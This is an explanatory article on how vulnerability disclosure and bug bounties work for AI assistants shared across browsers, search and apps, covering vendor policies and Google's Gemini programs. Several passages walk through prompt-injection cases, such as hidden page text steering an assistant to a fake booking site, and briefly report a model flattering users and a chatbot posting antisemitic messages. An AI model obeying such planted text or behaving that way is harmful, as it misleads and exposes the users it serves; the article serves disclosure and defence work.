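# Vulnerability disclosure for AI features that run in several products

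## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what changes when the flaw is in a shared AI feature?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the maker of a product, and later its users, that the product has a security flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing at once, which informs attackers before anybody has fixed the flaw, and keeping quiet, which leaves it in place. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the details are published after a fix or an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has brokered such arrangements since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

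Suppose a company offers one AI assistant through a panel in its web browser, a box on its search page, and a phone app. Each place where users meet the assistant is called a surface. A researcher asks the browser panel to summarize a page about hotel prices. The page also contains white text on a white background, which a human reader can't see. The assistant treats that text as an instruction, and its summary sends the reader to a fake booking site.

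*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, calls the researcher the finder, and also the reporter once they write to the company. The company is the vendor, and whoever must install the repair is the deployer, which for a phone app means every user. A coordinator is an outside party, such as CERT/CC, that helps when a vendor does not answer or when several vendors share the problem. The guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know, and when? The second question is harder than the first when the flaw is in a shared assistant.

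After the report arrives, the vendor's security team triages it, which means checking the report, trying to reproduce the flaw, rating it and assigning it to a team. Some reports fail at this stage because they leave out too much or describe a problem the vendor already knows about. The assigned team then prepares a fix, and the researcher may confirm that it works. Until then, those who know about the flaw usually agree not to publish it, an agreement called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an embargo of a few months as the older norm in computer security. CERT/CC warns that each additional party and each additional week makes a leak more likely, and it treats evidence of real attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner.

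The process ends in an advisory, a public notice about the flaw, often with a CVE identifier (the flaw's number in a public catalog). Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2022), suggests that an advisory explain the flaw and its impact, name the affected products and users, and list what people can do. Users of conventional software need the advisory to learn that there is an update to install. But if an assistant runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can make a server-side fix, which reaches everyone without any installation, and users may never hear that there was a flaw.

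Many vendors have a disclosure program, which is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws. The rules set the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw the program accepts, and may promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used this distinction to sort the policies of 264 AI vendors, and counted a bare email address with a few lines of text as neither. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term more loosely and also counts public recognition as a bounty. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates vendors that pay for reports from those that only accept them. Payment also brings conditions. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and only if that person gives it time to make a repair before publishing,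 according to Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behavior that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting system for AI problems, defines a flaw in nearly the same words but includes violations of any policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. It uses "vulnerability" only for conditions that may lead to an incident, as security professionals do, and notes that safety engineers call much the same thing a hazard. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The hidden hotel text is therefore a flaw and a vulnerability from the day it works, and it becomes an incident when a traveler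 pays the fake site.

This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in content that an AI feature reads, and the feature follows them against the user's interest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant can do this without touching the recruiter's system because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model reliably separates commands from material to read.

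Programmers fixed a similar confusion in databases, called SQL injection, by passing outside input in a form the database cannot execute. David C thinks language models may never have a comparable fix. OpenAI is no more hopeful of a complete solution in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about its browser, and compares the problem to scams aimed at people.

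In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, whose own input makes the model produce something its rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google kept jailbreaks out of its bounty partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. Vendors often class the result as a content issue, meaning a false, offensive or forbidden output, and handle it separately from security flaws. Microsoft rates manipulation of a model's answers by its security impact and assesses content under its separate responsible-AI principles. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google again excluded jailbreaks, describing them as content-related, when it opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a jailbreak that works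 across many dangerous requests is a public safety problem, and that a feedback button gives the finder no room to explain the method.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities need their own rules. Piao and colleagues describe two views. The first is that these flaws are special because attackers exploit behavior that the system learned from data and no programmer wrote. The second is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it passed through a database or a language model. The second view is enough to decide that the hotel page deserves a security team's attention, but the team also needs to know the mechanism to work out which products are at risk.

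### The layers of an AI feature

An assistant looks like a single thing on the screen, but several layers produce each answer, and different people control them.

The model is at the bottom, and only its supplier, the company that trains and serves it, can change it. A new version takes longer than any other repair the supplier can make. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year. Each needed further training, then automated tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small share of users. Restoring an older version is quicker. After an update in April 2025 made the model flatter its users, OpenAI restored the previous version in around 24 hours. But a rollback helps only if the older version lacks the flaw, and nobody can assume that with prompt injection.

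The next layer is tuning and the system prompt. Tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a use. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product adds to the user's request. It usually belongs to the integrator, the company that builds the model into a product, and two products on one model can have different prompts. The system prompt is also the fastest part to edit. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's late on a Sunday night, as a stopgap before the rollback began on Monday. Quick edits can also be risky. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep answers short. It withdrew the line four days later, after wider tests showed a 3% drop on one measure, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

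The code that gathers context and calls tools sits above the prompt. It fetches the web page or email, selects what to pass to the model, and carries out the actions the model proposes. Much of it runs on servers, so the integrator can repair it quickly once someone has located the fault. But locating the fault can be slow, and Anthropic needed more than a week to trace a bug in Claude Code that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

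Faults in this code can also look like faults in the model. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and readers could not tell from the posts whether the model or the code around it was at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an update to the surrounding code, which had brought discarded instructions back into use and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

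How an update reaches users also depends on the surface. A vendor can change a website on its own servers, but a browser or phone app has to reach each device as a new version. Google's Chrome moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle on desktop, Android and iOS on September 8, 2026 (Mason and Ravichandran, *Fresher features, faster fixes*, 2026). Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023, according to their earlier notice, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026). Organizations that cannot keep up with the two-week cycle may stay on a slower channel.

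The last layer is the user's account and data. The user, or an employer's administrator, controls what the assistant can reach and can often change it in a minute. OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas assistant logged out of their accounts when a task does not require logging in. This layer seldom causes a flaw, but it largely determines how much damage a flaw can do. David C reasons that if an assistant can send email, the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the email tool.

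### One symptom, three possible causes

The invented company's security team now has a report about its browser panel, and at least three explanations fit it.

The model may have followed the hidden text even though the page was clearly labeled as outside material. Or the fault may be in a server program that prepares web pages for both the browser panel and the phone app, and that drops the label. The search page in this example wouldn't go through that program, because it gets its text from the search index through other code. Or the fault may be in the browser panel alone, if it copies the page's invisible text and sends it as though the user had typed it.

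| Where the cause lies | Affected products | Who repairs it | How the repair arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Browser, search page, phone app, and other companies' products on the same model version | Model supplier | New model version, with edited system prompts in the meantime |
| Shared server code | Browser and phone app | Team that runs the page-reading program | Server-side fix |
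| Browser panel | Browser only | Browser team | Browser update |

The researcher saw the same thing in all three cases. To help tell them apart, the researcher can try the page on the other two surfaces. If the phone app also recommends the fake site, the fault is probably not in the browser alone. If it doesn't, the researcher learns much less, because Brown and Jaycox point out that an input may produce the bad response only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, twenty attempts on a vulnerable phone app would all fail to produce the bad response about 82% of the time.

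The three causes can also combine. If David C is right that language models cannot enforce a boundary between commands and material, then the model contributes to every indirect prompt injection. It is therefore more useful to ask which safeguard should have stopped the attack and which products rely on it. OpenAI's December 2025 update to Atlas included both a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it. The invented company could close the reported case within days by stopping its browser from sending invisible text, but the same instruction in visible text might still work on all three surfaces.

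A case from spring 2026 shows how misleading the symptom can be, although it involved quality, not security. Users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, which affected Claude Code, the Cowork app and a toolkit for building agents. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline. They did not affect Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly, so anyone who blamed the model would have wrongly listed the API as affected.

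### Routing, reproduction, rating and coordination

Uncertainty about the cause immediately makes it hard to route the report, which means getting it to a program that will accept it and a team that can act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to pass a report to the people responsible for the affected product, but this works only if somebody knows which product that is. The researcher with the hotel page might reasonably write to the browser's program, the assistant's program or the model supplier. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know what reporting channels existed, and that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

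Flaws in AI features are harder to reproduce than flaws in ordinary software. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff have sometimes failed to reproduce a flaw from a well-written report with a clear video, because closely related models respond differently and tuning varies between products and over time. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in their survey had a set field only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text.

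Rating a flaw means deciding how serious it is, and a flaw in a shared feature may be more serious in one product than in another. On the invented search page, the assistant can only write text, so it might show a bad link. In the browser, where the user is logged in to a bank and an email account, the same model reading the same hidden text might be able to act on it. A single rating for both products would overstate the risk on the search page or understate it in the browser.

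Coordination means getting everyone affected to fix the flaw and publish on compatible dates. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness, so the finder often has to notify each company separately. Suppose the hotel flaw comes from the shared model, and another company has built that model into its product. The search page could have a stopgap the same evening and the browser an update within two weeks, while the other company may not yet know it has a problem. If the researcher publishes once the browser is fixed, the other company's customers are exposed.

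## Which AI flaws do vendors agree to receive?

The broadest evidence on which AI flaws vendors agree to receive comes from Piao and colleagues, who published their study of 264 AI vendors in September 2025 and later revised it. They read the vendors' written policies but did not test how vendors respond to real reports, so a vendor may accept more or fewer kinds of flaws in practice than the results suggest.

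### How the study worked

The researchers chose vendors from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories, including models, code assistants and conversational platforms. They did this to avoid relying on companies' own claims, since many advertise AI that their products barely use. Merging products from the same company left 264 vendors. The researchers excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their website, as many integrators do. A preliminary look at smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI suggested that they had not yet written rules for AI flaws, so the results probably overstate how common such rules are among integrators.

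The researchers then searched for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard format for listing where to send reports), on bounty platforms such as HackerOne, through search engines and on the vendor's own site. They found 168 documents, divided them into 1,011 parts and sorted the parts under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal protection.

Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team split the relevant passages into 422 short units, and two researchers independently labeled the same 100. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then labeled the rest. The team also collected older versions of the 48 policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, and found 205 changes related to AI between 2018 and August 2025.

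### What vendors accept

The researchers found no disclosure channel, not even an email address, for 36% of the vendors. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% ran a disclosure program without payment. The remaining 21 vendors offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% of all vendors mentioned AI flaws anywhere. Among model suppliers, about half mentioned AI flaws and 8% had no channel.

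Piao and colleagues classified the vendors as "proactive" (46), "silent" (115) or "restrictive" (103). The proactive group includes nine companies with detailed AI rules, among them Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, 29 that only added AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight that send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. Of the restrictive vendors, 96 had no channel for any kind of flaw, and only seven refused AI reports outright.

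The silent vendors had a policy or a bounty platform listing that did not mention AI. Some accept AI reports anyway. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI rules in its policy, yet it fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. A researcher who found a similar flaw could not have known beforehand that Cursor would accept the report.

For the vendors that did take a position, the researchers counted how often they placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope. These are the main results:

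| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a falsehood the model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

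The counts are very small. No more than 14 of the 264 vendors took a written position on prompt injection. If two vendors switched from rejecting jailbreaks to accepting them, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 45%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

A yes-or-no answer can also leave out a condition. The researchers used one category for all prompt injection, but Microsoft's rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot exclude only injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker. The hidden hotel text from the earlier example would not be excluded on that ground if it harmed the reader, even though "prompt injection" appears on Microsoft's list of exclusions.

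Vendors gave several reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behavior was expected. Five objected that the flaws could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two did not think they could patch them. A flaw that is hard to reproduce or patch is a problem for the vendor, but it may still be harmful.

Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly price them like conventional ones. The researchers found public prices for 33 bounties. Twenty used the same scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

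### How the rules developed

Most AI rules are recent. The earliest change in the study dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The researchers date Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, which seems too early, since the term came into use only in 2022. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

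Academic work on a flaw often came long before vendors explicitly agreed to receive reports of it. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft, the first vendors in the sample to explicitly accept such reports, did so in 2023. Vendors may have handled the problem internally or accepted reports under their general rules during those seven years, so the gap doesn't prove that they ignored it.

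Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the sampled vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. This gap does not measure neglect, because the incident database depends on news coverage and public submissions, which favor embarrassing public failures over security flaws that a vendor quietly fixed. The researchers recommend separate reporting channels and monitoring, rather than asking vendors to put these problems in scope.

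### Judging a flaw by its outcome

The table gives some support to the outcome-based view that leaked data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. When vendors described AI flaws by the security goal at stake, such as keeping one customer's data from another, they accepted 29 of 32. They were less willing to accept flaws they described by technique, such as jailbreaking. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because model extraction and data poisoning are also techniques, and nearly every vendor that mentioned them accepted them. It probably also matters whose interests are at stake, since model extraction threatens the vendor's own property.

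Google's AI bounty of October 2025 is an example of the outcome-based approach. Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, although SecurityWeek listed prompt injections among the exclusions. Hidden text that made an assistant forward private email should qualify because of the leak, even though the attacker used prompt injection.

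This approach is useful for shared features because the finder doesn't need to know whether the model, the server code or the browser panel was at fault to show that an email leaked.

But a strict outcome test could also lead a vendor to accept a report of a flaw on one surface and reject a report of the same flaw on another. If hidden text makes the invented search page recommend the fake booking site, no account has changed and no data has leaked, so a vendor might dismiss the result as misleading content, even though an outsider planted the text. In the browser panel, the same text might reach the user's email and cause an obvious leak. The rejected report might have been the first warning of a fault in the shared model.

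Vendors also have to decide which outcomes should count as flaws. Traditional security rules protect a system, its owner and its users. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, as Piao and colleagues point out, but people expect AI vendors to prevent comparable misuse. Most of the disagreement about jailbreaks comes from that expectation.

### Should vendors accept jailbreaks?

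Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations from its first criteria for AI reports. In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Harm within a user's own session is difficult to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter earns a reward. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible. Brown and Jaycox also conceded that jailbreaks do real harm, and announced plans to fund selected researchers to study them.

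The point about the user's own session is convincing when somebody tricks an assistant into swearing, but much weaker when the user wants help with an attack, because the victims are outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them plan attacks. Such harm is difficult to assess, but companies have begun to try. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades cyberattack jailbreaks partly by how much they add to the tools attackers already have. Quartz (2026) reported that Google is one of the companies working on it. The draft does not cover weapons or other dangers.

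Duplicates are mainly a problem for programs that pay. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a fixed set of harmful biological questions and grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy. That makes reports easier to compare, but Anthropic keeps the grading rubric private and makes the final decision itself. A vendor that only wants to learn about jailbreaks could skip the payment, and then it would not matter who reported one first. Anthropic runs an unpaid program like this for cyberattack jailbreaks.

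Most vendors with a written position accept reports of prompt injection, even though OpenAI expects no complete solution to it. An endless supply of jailbreaks therefore does not by itself justify refusing reports of them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has observed that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial and can be expensive or reduce performance. A partial fix may still be useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

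Universal jailbreaks also seem easier for outsiders to find in some models than in others. Research by one of those two authors found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models, using simple public techniques. Anthropic's outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours with Claude Fable 5, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But days after the launch, the US government shut down access to the model because of an alleged narrower jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic later restored access.

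A better objection is that reading the reports takes time. Google received just over 140 AI reports in its program's first year, and about one in six led to a fix, about the same rate as in its other programs. But that program excluded jailbreaks, and sending reports has since become much easier. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Inviting people to report every jailbreak could be worse, since anyone can make another variant by rewording a request.

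Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that if vendors refuse private reports, researchers will publish working jailbreaks, sell them or keep quiet. Researchers who do report may take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers can break a vendor's usage rules, and the vendor's promise not to sue may not cover types of flaws it excludes. Bounty programs can also have severe confidentiality terms. Anthropic's biological program, for example, forbids participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Both authors have a stake, since one has reported jailbreaks himself and the other runs an organization that tests models for developers, but anyone can check the terms they complain about.

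In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre said that bounties for jailbreaks could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported. They also warned that triage could take a lot of work and that having a program does not in itself make a model safer. They advised defining the scope clearly, dealing with weaknesses found internally before opening the program, and making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that they wanted developers to have mature security management first, since a company without it might mishandle the reports.

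These arguments favor accepting reports of jailbreaks that are universal or seriously help an attacker, through a channel where the finder can explain the method. Users can report isolated bad answers with the feedback button. Vendors also have to read the reports they receive. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

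### Changes since August 2025

Several large vendors have changed their rules since the period the study covers, and its description of OpenAI is out of date. Piao and colleagues put OpenAI in the group that directs reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. But in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that covers some prompt injections, while keeping jailbreaks for occasional private campaigns. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI also raised rewards in its separate security bounty, with the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average.

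Microsoft made all its online services eligible for bounties by default in December 2025, including those built on outside companies' components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025). As of May 2026, however, Microsoft's Copilot rules still listed inaccurate content among the issues that typically earn no bounty.

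Google excluded jailbreaks from its 2025 AI bounty, arguing that a reward program was the wrong format for content issues. Anthropic accepts them through an unpaid program, launched after the dispute over Fable 5, that anyone can join without a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that participants may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. They found no comparable openness for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. In August 2026, they still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that exclude jailbreaks altogether.

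## How does Google divide reports about Gemini among its programs?

Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them. People use it on its own website and phone apps, in Search, in Gmail and other office software, and through a panel in the Chrome browser. A report about Gemini may belong to Google's AI, Chrome, Mobile, Cloud or Abuse program, or to the general program for Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

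A finder can place most reports by asking whether the AI model is essential to the attack. If it is, the report usually belongs to the AI program; otherwise, it belongs to the program that covers the faulty code. Reports about the Chrome panel are harder to place because the Chrome program has its own categories for AI features. For doubtful cases, Google recommends the general program.

### From the Abuse program to a separate AI program

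Google began offering rewards for flaws in generative AI in October 2023 and put these reports in its Abuse program (Richardson and Hansen, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One example is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps to shift a business's rating without detection. Google can't fix that by removing the review feature, so it has to limit the misuse. Prompt injection fits the definition fairly well, since an assistant would lose much of its value if it stopped reading web pages and email.

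As of March 2025, the AI criteria in those rules mostly required harm to a victim. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. It accepted extraction of training data only if the data was sensitive and not public. Tampering with training data qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Google also rejected reports of harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as asking a model to find flaws in open-source code that public scanners could also find.

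Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on the likely harm and the probability of an attack. A report of a high-impact attack with a medium probability earned between $3,133.70 and $5,000. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google paid just over $50,000 in total in the first year. That averages about $360 for each of about 140 reports, or roughly $2,100 for each report that led to a fix, if Google paid only for those.

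Payments rose sharply in April 2025, when Google held an invitation-only hacking event for AI in Tokyo. Google received more than 70 reports there and paid more than $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. Six months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) reported in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google had paid over $430,000 in total for all AI-related flaws.

These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first year and the Tokyo event alone add up to at least $450,000. Google may have counted some of the Tokyo rewards under other programs. Still, most of the money seems to have gone to invited researchers at one event, so the total is a poor guide to what other researchers could expect to earn.

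Google opened the separate AI program on October 6, 2025, and moved AI-related issues there from the Abuse program. It also put the rewards for security flaws and abuse risks in one table. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. S1, the most serious, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data in a way that clearly affects security.

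A single panel now judges all these reports and awards the highest amount available for either kind of problem. This is better for finders, who no longer have to choose between calling a problem a security flaw and calling it an abuse risk. If hidden text makes Gemini forward a user's email to a stranger, for example, either label could fit, because private data leaked and the attacker misused a feature that was working as designed.

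### What each program covers

The AI program covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An issue doesn't qualify just because it affects Gemini. If an ordinary web flaw lets another site read a user's Gemini chats, the report should go to the general program because the attacker doesn't need the model. The forwarded email is an AI issue because the attack depends on Gemini following the hidden text.

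Some attacks need both kinds of weakness. An attacker might trick Gemini into writing a link that contains private data, and rely on a fault in the web page that opens the link automatically. Fixing either weakness would stop the attack. The AI program should accept a report of such an attack, since its definition requires only that the model be an integral part of the flaw.

| Program | What it covers | Where other reports go |
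|---|---|---|
| AI | Security flaws and abuse risks in which a generative AI system plays an integral part | Content issues go to the feedback function in the product |
| Chrome | Security flaws in the browser, with categories for AI features since 2025 | Flaws in Google's servers go to the general program; flaws in outside components also go to their makers |
| Mobile | Google's own Android apps | Chrome on Android goes to the Chrome program; Android itself goes to the Android and devices program |
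| Cloud | Google Cloud products and web services that handle fairly sensitive user data | Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, goes to the general program |
| Abuse | Harmful misuse of features in Google's services | AI-related issues go to the AI program |
| General | Web services of Google and other Alphabet companies that handle fairly sensitive user data | Staff may pass reports to a more suitable program |

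The Mobile, Cloud and general entries are based on rules that predate the AI program. Under those rules, an ordinary flaw in Gmail's website still belongs to the general program. A prompt injection against Gemini in Gmail belongs to the AI program, because that program now lists Gmail's AI features among its most important targets.

Google also moves reports between programs itself. In its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the company promises to pass a report to another panel if that would earn the finder more. Similarly, the Mobile rules ask anyone who finds a vulnerability in the Gmail app on Android to report it once, to the Mobile program. Google's staff then work out whether the finder is due a bonus from other programs. Choosing the wrong form therefore matters less, provided that the person who first reads the report recognizes where it belongs.

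The handover to the feedback function is different because it takes a content report out of the reward system. Kotsovinos and Flynn defend this by noting that the function automatically records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they often lack much the same details. A finder who uses a security form has to collect them by hand, and may have no way of knowing which model version produced an answer.

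### How much the same flaw pays

The AI program sorts products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes less central Workspace applications, AI Studio (a site where developers try out Gemini models) and Jules (a programming assistant). Most of Google's other AI integrations fall into a tier called "other."

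Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. Reports of sensitive data theft earn up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier. Google then adjusts the amount for report quality, using the same multipliers as its other programs. Under the Cloud and Mobile rules, an exceptional report earns 1.5 times the normal reward and a poor one earns half.

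Suppose a finder shows that hidden text can make an assistant send a user's private data to an attacker. With those multipliers, the maximum rewards would be:

| Where the finder shows the leak | Tier | Poor report | Good report | Exceptional report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature in Search | Flagship | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| AI Studio | Standard | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Minor integration | Other | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

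If the hidden text changed the victim's account instead, a good report would earn up to $20,000 in Search and $15,000 in AI Studio. An exceptional report on the Search flaw would reach $30,000, the program's maximum.

Few outsiders are likely to reach that maximum. The Cloud program's higher multiplier requires a report to include both a proposed fix and a root cause analysis. Outsiders can sometimes provide these for an Android app, whose code runs on their own phones, but doing so is much harder for Gemini because they can't access its model or server code.

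Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google pays at most $5,000 for less serious problems, including flaws that help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). For a phishing flaw to qualify, Google requires the attacker to plant web code that persists on a Google-branded site, affects other users and carries no warning that it is user-generated. In the earlier example of the invented hotel page, a single summary that sends travelers to a fake booking site would probably not qualify, even if a traveler lost money because of it.

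The tiers also give finders a reason to look beyond the product where they first notice a problem. If a flaw in a minor integration comes from the shared model, showing the same leak in Search could add $5,000 to the reward. Google benefits by learning that the flaw also affects a more important product.

Someone who shows the same flaw in three products probably won't earn three rewards. Under the Mobile rules, Google treats reports about the same faulty software library as duplicates, even when they concern different apps, because they have the same root cause. The Abuse rules allow the panel to pay once for several closely related reports. If Google applies the same reasoning to a shared model, a finder would do best to cover all the affected products in one report and put the most serious result first.

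Chrome has a separate reward scale. As of March 2025, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $25,000 for an excellent report of a high-impact leak of user information, $10,000 for one with moderate impact and $2,000 for lesser cases. Google added its AI categories to the program later that year. eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* reports a $20,000 reward for breaching the security of the browser's AI features.

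A data leak through Chrome's AI panel could therefore earn more than the same leak through Search, where the limit is $15,000 before any multiplier. The browser assistant's greater access may justify the higher reward, but the finder's payment then depends on whether Google treats a flaw as a Chrome problem or a Gemini problem.

### Gemini's panel in Chrome

The panel is the least clear case because it combines code in the browser with a model on Google's servers. If a crafted page makes the panel crash in a way that lets an attacker run code on the user's computer, the report clearly belongs to the Chrome program. If a page manipulates the model through hidden text, the report fits both programs. The AI program's definition covers flaws that depend on interaction with a generative model, and the Chrome program has reward categories for flaws in Chrome's AI features.

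The older Chrome rules suggest one way to decide. Google asked finders to send flaws in its server-side services to the general program, so the Chrome program was mainly for reports that would lead to a change in the browser. By that reasoning, the finder should use the Chrome program if the panel sends invisible text to the model as though the user had typed it, and the AI program if the panel labels the text correctly but the model follows instructions in it anyway.

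The finder usually can't see what the panel sends, so it makes sense to report the flaw to the Chrome program, explain that the cause may lie in Gemini, and say whether the same page also affects Gemini's own website. If the finder sends a separate report to each program, two teams could investigate the same flaw without knowing about each other. HashJack, a prompt injection technique aimed at browser assistants, has already gone through two Google programs.

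### AI answers in Search

A report about an AI answer on Google's search page belongs in the AI program, even when the user opens the page in Chrome. Google's servers generate the answer and the browser only displays it, and the AI program lists the AI features of Search as flagship targets.

The finder can check by repeating the search in another company's browser. If the problem appears there too, Chrome isn't the cause. Failing to reproduce it there proves little, as with the hotel page.

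A user might also open the Gemini panel in Chrome while looking at an AI answer in Search, and the panel may read that answer. An instruction planted in a website could then pass through the search answer and take effect only in the panel. The finder can check for this by closing the panel and trying again. If the search answer is merely odd without the panel, but with the panel open Gemini tries to read the user's email, the serious harm occurs in Chrome. The report should still describe both steps, because fixing the panel would leave the planted text in Search.

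### Gemini on Android phones

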